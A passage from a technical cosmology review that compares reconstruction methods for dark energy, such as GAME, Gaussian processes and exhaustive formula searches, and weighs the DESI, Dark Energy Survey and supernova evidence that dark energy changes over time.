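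They also decline to attach a statistical significance to the 16.6. A search through so many formulas would find some improvement even if the standard model were true. In early tests they penalized the structure of the formulas, but the penalty was so strong that no departure from the standard model survived. Description length explains why, because it would add 4.2 to χ² for each of the about 25 symbols in their best pair, or roughly 100 in total, which is six times the improvement. Running the search on mock data from the standard model would show how large a drop in χ² arises by chance, without requiring a choice of penalty per symbol.

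### What has been compared directly

The GAME preprint compares GAME only with the baseline method, and in June 2026 Peronaci still listed a comparison with Gaussian processes as a next step. Jiang and colleagues compare Gaussian processes only with each other. Artola and colleagues adapt GAME's average but don't test it against another method.

The published results can't replace a direct comparison, because the methods used different data:

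| Method | What limits wiggles | Data | Result for dark energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAME | Roughness | Chronometers; supernovae | Agrees with the standard model |
| Gaussian processes (Jiang and colleagues) | Kernel | Chronometers | Agrees with the standard model |
| Weighted function regression (González-Fuentes and Gómez-Valent) | Number of parameters | Supernovae, DESI, microwave background | w crosses −1 at z ≈ 0.4 |
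| Exhaustive search (Borghetto and colleagues) | Length of formula | Supernovae, DESI, microwave background | w crosses −1 at z ≈ 0.6 |
| Scalar-tensor search (Artola and colleagues) | The theory's equations | Supernovae, DESI, microwave background, growth of structure | w below −1 in the past, near −1 today |

The methods that found changing dark energy all used data from DESI and the microwave background, while the two that agree with the standard model used neither. This difference in data explains the split at least as well as the differences in method do. GAME's agreement with the standard model is therefore not evidence that the other results are artefacts of their formulas, and those results do not show that GAME has missed something.

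A fair comparison would give every method the same mock measurements, the same treatment of shared errors and the same matter density. Each team would fix its kernel, grammar or rule for λ before seeing the true curves. The comparison should also include the smoothing spline, since it takes almost no computation.

The true curves should include the standard model and several histories in which dark energy changes. The changing history used by Jiang and colleagues alters H(z) by only 1 per cent, which is too little for chronometers to detect. The "smooth" history of Seikel and Clarkson raises H(z) by 16 per cent at z = 1, which is probably too easy to detect with good data. Histories between these two would show how large a change each method can detect.

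Three results would matter most: the typical error in the slope in its own units, how often the 68 per cent band contains the truth, and how often each method detects a real change when all methods have the same false-alarm rate. With 20 sets of random errors, as in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a correct 68 per cent band could easily contain the truth at a given redshift 58 to 78 per cent of the time. With 100 sets, the uncertainty falls to about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Testing GAME on 100 sets for each of two true curves would take 30,000 runs of the search, while a Gaussian process could fit all 200 sets in minutes on a laptop.

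## Whether dark energy changes, and what GAME can add

Fits that combine distances from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, with supernovae and the cosmic microwave background favor dark energy that grew denser until about 4 billion years ago and has thinned since. The significance of this change is now a little over 3σ, short of the 5σ that physicists usually require for a discovery. The only DESI result the GAME preprint uses is a matter density, and its error bars are too wide to determine whether dark energy changes.

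### Measuring distances from the pattern of galaxies

For its first few hundred thousand years, the universe was a hot gas in which sound waves spread outwards from every dense spot. The waves stopped when the gas cooled enough for light to escape, and left a slight excess of matter at the distance they had reached. This distance, the sound horizon r_d, has since grown with the expansion to about 147 megaparsecs, or 480 million light years. Pairs of galaxies are slightly more common at this separation than at shorter or longer ones. Cosmologists call the pattern baryon acoustic oscillations.

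DESI uses the sound horizon, r_d, as a ruler both across the sky and along the line of sight. In the standard model with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30, the ruler at z = 1 spans an angle of r_d/D_M, or about 2.5 degrees, where D_M is today's distance to the galaxies. Along the line of sight, it spans a redshift interval of r_d H(z)/c, or about 0.06. This interval gives the expansion rate directly, apart from the unknown factor r_d.

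Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, measured the pattern from three years of observations of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. They added measurements from distant hydrogen, which absorbs some of the light from quasars behind it. Their distance measurements run from about redshift z = 0.3 to z = 2.33.

### What DESI's second data release found

The standard model fits DESI's distances well by themselves, with a matter density of 0.298 ± 0.009, but no single matter density suits DESI, the microwave background and supernovae together. The microwave background gives 0.317 ± 0.007, and its data disagree with DESI's at 2.3σ. Supernovae give higher values still, which differ from DESI's by 1.7σ for Pantheon+, 2.1σ for Union3 and 2.9σ for the original Dark Energy Survey sample.

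A constant w other than −1 hardly improves the fit to the data, so Abdul Karim and colleagues let w change over time. They use the Chevallier–Polarski–Linder formula, in which w is w₀ today and approaches w₀ + wₐ in the distant past. The standard model has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

| Data combined with DESI | w₀ | wₐ | Redshift where w = −1 | Drop in χ² | Significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
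| Microwave background | −0.42 ± 0.21 | −1.75 ± 0.58 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 3.1σ |
| The same, plus Pantheon+ | −0.838 ± 0.055 | −0.62 (+0.22, −0.19) | 0.35 | 10.7 | 2.8σ |
| The same, plus Union3 | −0.667 ± 0.088 | −1.09 (+0.31, −0.27) | 0.44 | 17.4 | 3.8σ |
| The same, plus Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.752 ± 0.057 | −0.86 (+0.23, −0.20) | 0.41 | 21.0 | 4.2σ |

The last three rows all include the microwave background. The crossing redshifts follow from the central values of w₀ and wₐ.

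Adding two parameters to a model always improves its fit somewhat. If the standard model is true and the error bars are right, the chance that they lower χ² by at least Δ is exp(−Δ/2). This chance is about 1 in 200 for the fit with Pantheon+ and 1 in 36,000 for the fit with the Dark Energy Survey. DESI's distances alone give only 1.7σ.

In the Pantheon+ fit, the density of dark energy was 24 per cent below today's value at z = 2, rose to 7 per cent above it at z = 0.35, and then declined. Yet H(z)/H0 differs by at most 2 per cent from its value in the standard model with the same matter density. Cosmologists can see such a small effect only because DESI, supernova and microwave background data together give very precise distances.

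Popular accounts such as *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) sometimes describe this as a slowing expansion. But H falls in the standard model too, and in the Pantheon+ fit the expansion is still accelerating today, though about a third less strongly than in the standard model. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) also reported in June that the acceleration continues. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, but the w₀ and wₐ formula can't be used to judge that, because with a negative wₐ it makes w grow without limit in the future, which nobody takes literally.

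### Checks without the formula

In a companion paper, the DESI collaboration tried other formulas for w(z), reconstructions without a formula, and a separate constant value of w in each redshift bin. According to Abdul Karim and colleagues, these gave a similar history. With the original Dark Energy Survey supernovae, w in the lowest-redshift bin was above −1 at high significance.

As an independent check, Li and Wang (2025), in *Reconstructing dark energy with model independent methods after DESI DR2 BAO*, divided the redshift range up to z = 2.4 into three, four or five equal bins and fitted a constant w in each. With three bins and Pantheon+, they found w = −0.926 ± 0.028 below z = 0.8, −1.71 ± 0.22 from z = 0.8 to 1.6, and −0.92 ± 0.90 from z = 1.6 to 2.4. Across all their binnings and supernova samples, w in the lowest bin was between −0.86 and −0.93, which is 2.1σ to 3.7σ from −1. Fits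 with smooth polynomials gave the same broad pattern.

This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from the w₀ and wₐ formula. But the different binnings reuse the same distances, so an error in the distances would affect them all. The evidence is weaker when the analysis assumes less about the shape of w(z). With five bins and Pantheon+, w is 2.1σ from −1 in the lowest bin and at most 1.6σ from −1 in the others.

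*Reconstruction of dark energy using DESI DR2* applies a Gaussian process to supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, measurements of H(z) and DESI's line-of-sight data. The expansion rate stays within 2σ of the standard model up to z = 2, although the average w crosses −1 at z ≈ 0.46. DESI's data tighten the result only slightly. The analysis fixes H0 at 73.6 for the supernovae and gamma-ray bursts and at 68.17 for the H(z) and DESI data. An error in either value would change the distances relative to their slopes and could look like a change in w, so I give this crossing less weight than the results from binning.

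### Results from 2026

*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* combines measurements from the Dark Energy Survey's full six years of data: supernovae, the sound-horizon pattern, and a joint analysis of galaxy clustering and weak lensing. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them. It depends on both distances and how quickly structure has grown.

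The survey's data alone give w₀ = −0.84 ± 0.10 and wₐ = −0.44, with an error of about 0.6 on wₐ. The table shows how far the results from various combinations of data are from a cosmological constant.

| Data | Distance from the standard model |
| --- | --- |
| Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2σ |
| DESI and microwave background | 2.9σ |
| DESI with clustering and lensing | 1.7σ |
| Everything | 3.0σ |
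| Everything except supernovae | 2.6σ |
| Everything except the microwave background | 2.3σ |
| Everything except the sound-horizon distances | 2.4σ |
| Everything except clustering and lensing | 3.2σ |

Clustering and lensing alone are consistent with a cosmological constant. With w held constant, *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) gives w = −1.12 (+0.26/−0.20). The preference for changing dark energy appears when the analysis combines clustering and lensing with other data.

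In September, *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey supernovae, using the same models, selection rules and corrections throughout. It also re-estimated the host galaxies' masses for over 98 per cent of the 2,884 supernovae. Together with DESI, the Dark Energy Survey's sound-horizon measurement and the microwave background, the supernovae give w₀ = −0.861 ± 0.04 and wₐ = −0.60 (+0.17, −0.09). The evidence for changing dark energy has a significance of 3.3σ or 3.1σ, depending on whether the comparison includes the parameters' prior probabilities.

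Whether the preference for changing dark energy has grown depends on the supernova sample. DESI's first data release gave about 2.5σ with Pantheon+, 3.5σ with Union3 and 3.9σ with the Dark Energy Survey. The second release raised all three figures, to between 2.8σ and 4.2σ. Corrections to the supernova data then narrowed the range to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, and the new combined sample gives almost the same result.

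This agreement has not settled the dispute. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) says more cautiously that the Dark Energy Survey's final results don't quite fit the leading theory.

### The sceptical case

Much of the early criticism concerned supernova calibration. The evidence for a high w₀ depends on comparing nearby supernovae, which older surveys mostly observed, with distant ones from newer surveys. In the original Dark Energy Survey sample, supernovae below z = 0.1 were about 0.03 magnitudes fainter, relative to the more distant ones, than the standard model fitted to the microwave background predicts. In Pantheon+ the gap was only 0.01 magnitudes.

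Efstathiou and other critics pointed out that the two samples gave different offsets between near and distant supernovae, even for the supernovae in both. Camilleri and colleagues replied that most of this difference comes from better models of supernova brightness and from corrections for supernovae too faint to detect. The Dark Energy Survey's later sample was more complete and needed smaller corrections, so comparing individual supernovae was misleading.

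That answers the specific objection, but the later recalibration supports the broader worry. It moved the constraints on changing dark energy from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but lowered the significance of the combined result by about 1σ. The supernovae, DESI and the microwave background each allow a long, narrow range of parameter values, so a small shift in one range can greatly change where all three overlap. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) finds that the recalibrated supernovae, combined with DESI and the microwave background, "do not strongly exclude a cosmological constant".

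Supernova calibration can't explain all of the preference for changing dark energy, because a preference of 2.6σ to 3.1σ remains without the supernovae. But this remaining preference depends on combining DESI with microwave background data, and the two disagree within the standard model. If either has an undetected error, a model with two extra parameters can fit that error and make it look like changing dark energy. Abdul Karim and colleagues consider the combination valid because the disagreement is below 3σ, but they accept that an unknown systematic error could be responsible.

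In the Dark Energy Survey's analysis, the best fit has w₀ above −1 and a negative wₐ whichever kind of data is omitted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those combinations share most of their data. A better test compares the survey alone with DESI plus the microwave background, which share almost no data. The survey favours changing dark energy at 2.2σ and the other pair at 2.9σ, both in the same direction. If they favoured the same w₀ and wₐ, together they would give nearly 4σ, but the full combination gives 3.0σ, so they evidently favour changes of different sizes.

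In the standard model, the new supernova sample gives a matter density of 0.310 ± 0.012, within 1σ of the values from DESI and the microwave background. This removes one of the original disagreements, so the case that dark energy changes now depends less on a conflict between supernovae and other data. Camilleri and colleagues still find strong tension between the microwave background and the combined distance data when they hold w constant.

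The choice of formula matters most for w today. Data from DESI and the microwave background constrain w best at z = 0.53, where it is −1.024 ± 0.043. The value of −0.42 for w₀ comes from extending the formula from that redshift to the present. The crossing of −1 also depends partly on the formula. If w is above −1 today, it must have been below −1 earlier to match the measured distance to the microwave background. Abdul Karim and colleagues report that models in which w never falls below −1 fit the data somewhat better than the standard model but not as well as the w₀ and wₐ formula.

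The strength of the case for changing dark energy also depends on the statistical test. Camilleri and colleagues find only a weak preference for it when they compare Bayesian evidence, which rises little when a model fits well in only a small part of a large range of parameter values. The size of that range is partly a matter of choice, so this doesn't refute the 3.3σ. But a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of getting so good a fit by luck doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that dark energy changes.

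Overall, the evidence gives good reason to test the standard model further but doesn't yet overturn it. The preference for changing dark energy has survived several supernova corrections and doesn't depend on a single formula, but no one kind of data shows it clearly, and its significance can still change by 1σ when a calibration improves.

### The Hubble tension

Letting dark energy change does not resolve the disagreement over H0. DESI gives H0 = 68.5 ± 0.6 under the standard model, with a sound horizon calculated from the abundances of light elements. This estimate uses no data from the microwave background, and it is 4.5σ below the SH0ES value of about 73. Letting w change widens the gap slightly, because the combined fits with supernovae then give values between 65.9 and 67.5. GAME reports no value of H0.

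### What GAME could detect

The table shows how many error bars would separate w from −1 if its value today were −0.8, which is close to the middle of the DESI fits that include supernovae. It uses both GAME's published errors and the wider ones that ordinary fits suggest.

| Data | Published error | Significance | Wider error | Significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronometers | 0.133 | 1.5σ | 0.5 | 0.4σ |
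| 15 invented points | 0.051 | 3.9σ | 0.1 | 2σ |
| Supernovae, at z = 0.02 | 0.024 | 8.3σ | 0.1 | 2σ |

With chronometer data, GAME would probably miss such a departure even if its published error were right. The 3.9σ figure for better H(z) measurements is encouraging, but it holds only if the reconstructed w would move to −0.8. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris have tested GAME only on a universe in which w is always −1.

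A history like the one DESI favours would be harder to detect than a constant w of −0.8. Suppose the Pantheon+ fit, with w₀ = −0.838, is the true history, and H(z) is measured at 15 evenly spaced points with the errors of GAME's second test. With the matter density known and the height of the curve free to adjust, the standard model would fit worse than the truth by only about 1 in χ² on average. Yet the published error of 0.051 on w today would make the same departure look like 3.2σ. Data that can barely separate the two complete curves can't measure their difference at a single redshift that well. To allow for this kind of history, the error on w today would have to be at least 0.15.

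Raising the average difference in χ² between the two histories to about 10 would require errors a third as large, or 0.7(1+z) per cent. The best chronometer in GAME's data has an error of 8 per cent. For real chronometers, the difference in χ² is well below 1.

Compared with the standard model, GAME's roughness penalty would slightly favour the curve that DESI favours, which is straighter and has about a third less roughness between z = 0 and z = 2. With H0 = 70, the slope of H(z) in the Pantheon+ fit rises from 44 at z = 0 to 53 at z = 0.5, while in the standard model with the same matter density it rises from 33 to 56.

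That helps if the change is real, but too large a λ could push the reconstructed value of w today above −1 even if the standard model is true. Anyone who finds such a departure with GAME should first check how often the same λ produces one in data simulated from the standard model.

### Why GAME's supernova result can be close to −1

GAME's supernova value for w, −0.995 ± 0.024 at z = 0.02, almost exactly matches the −0.995 ± 0.023 that Abdul Karim and colleagues get when they fit a constant w to DESI, the microwave background and Pantheon+. When w can change, the same data give w₀ = −0.838 and a value of −0.85 at z = 0.02, which seems to contradict GAME's result. The constant fit averages recent times, when w is above −1 in the changing model, with earlier times, when it is below −1.

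GAME is meant to estimate w at a single redshift, not an average, but the supernovae near z = 0.02 can't determine w by themselves, so GAME's smooth formulas must also draw on supernovae at higher redshifts. In the DESI fit, w averages about −0.96 between z = 0 and z = 0.5. If GAME's value reflects a range like this, it differs from the DESI fit by much less than a comparison at z = 0.02 implies.

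GAME also reconstructs the distances from supernovae alone, while the evidence for changing dark energy comes mostly from combining supernovae with other measurements. Even Pantheon+ and DESI together, without the microwave background, give w₀ = −0.89 ± 0.06, wₐ = −0.17 ± 0.46 and a preference for change of only 1.7σ. There is therefore little reason to expect an analysis of Pantheon+ alone to find a change.

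The assumed matter density explains little of the difference near z = 0. GAME uses 0.315 for its supernova value of w. Using 0.311, from the combined fit with Pantheon+, would raise that w by less than 0.01. Fits with other supernova samples give higher matter densities, which would lower GAME's w and move it further from DESI's w₀.

The size of the error bar matters more. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.145 at z = 0.02 would be 2.4σ with GAME's published error and 1.3σ with an error of 0.1. These figures are only rough because both estimates use Pantheon+.

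### Running GAME on DESI's distances

Related work has already applied genetic algorithms to DESI data. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris cite a paper in which Arjona and Nesseris used DESI's first release to reconstruct conditions suggested by string theory. Artola and colleagues later used a version of GAME's averaging step with DESI distances to reconstruct theories of gravity rather than H(z).

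DESI's line-of-sight measurements would suit GAME well. They give H(z) multiplied by r_d, and GAME already removes an unknown overall factor from every candidate formula. Unlike the Gaussian-process analysis, GAME would not need to assume a value for r_d. It would also need only one derivative to get w. The second data release has six such measurements, from z = 0.51 to z = 2.33.

The data have a gap below z = 0.51. Without other data, GAME would have to extrapolate the curve to z = 0 to find H0 and the present value of w, and an extrapolated slope is least reliable there.

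Supernovae could fill the gap if GAME searched for one formula for distance and scored it against both supernova and DESI data. The supernovae and DESI's measurements across the sky would constrain the formula's value, and DESI's line-of-sight measurements would constrain its slope. Each formula has an exact derivative, so the slope would be easy to calculate. A ripple too small to detect in the supernova data would raise χ² if it changed the slope at DESI's redshifts. The search could reject a formula with such a ripple while it was running, instead of relying on the roughness penalty afterwards.
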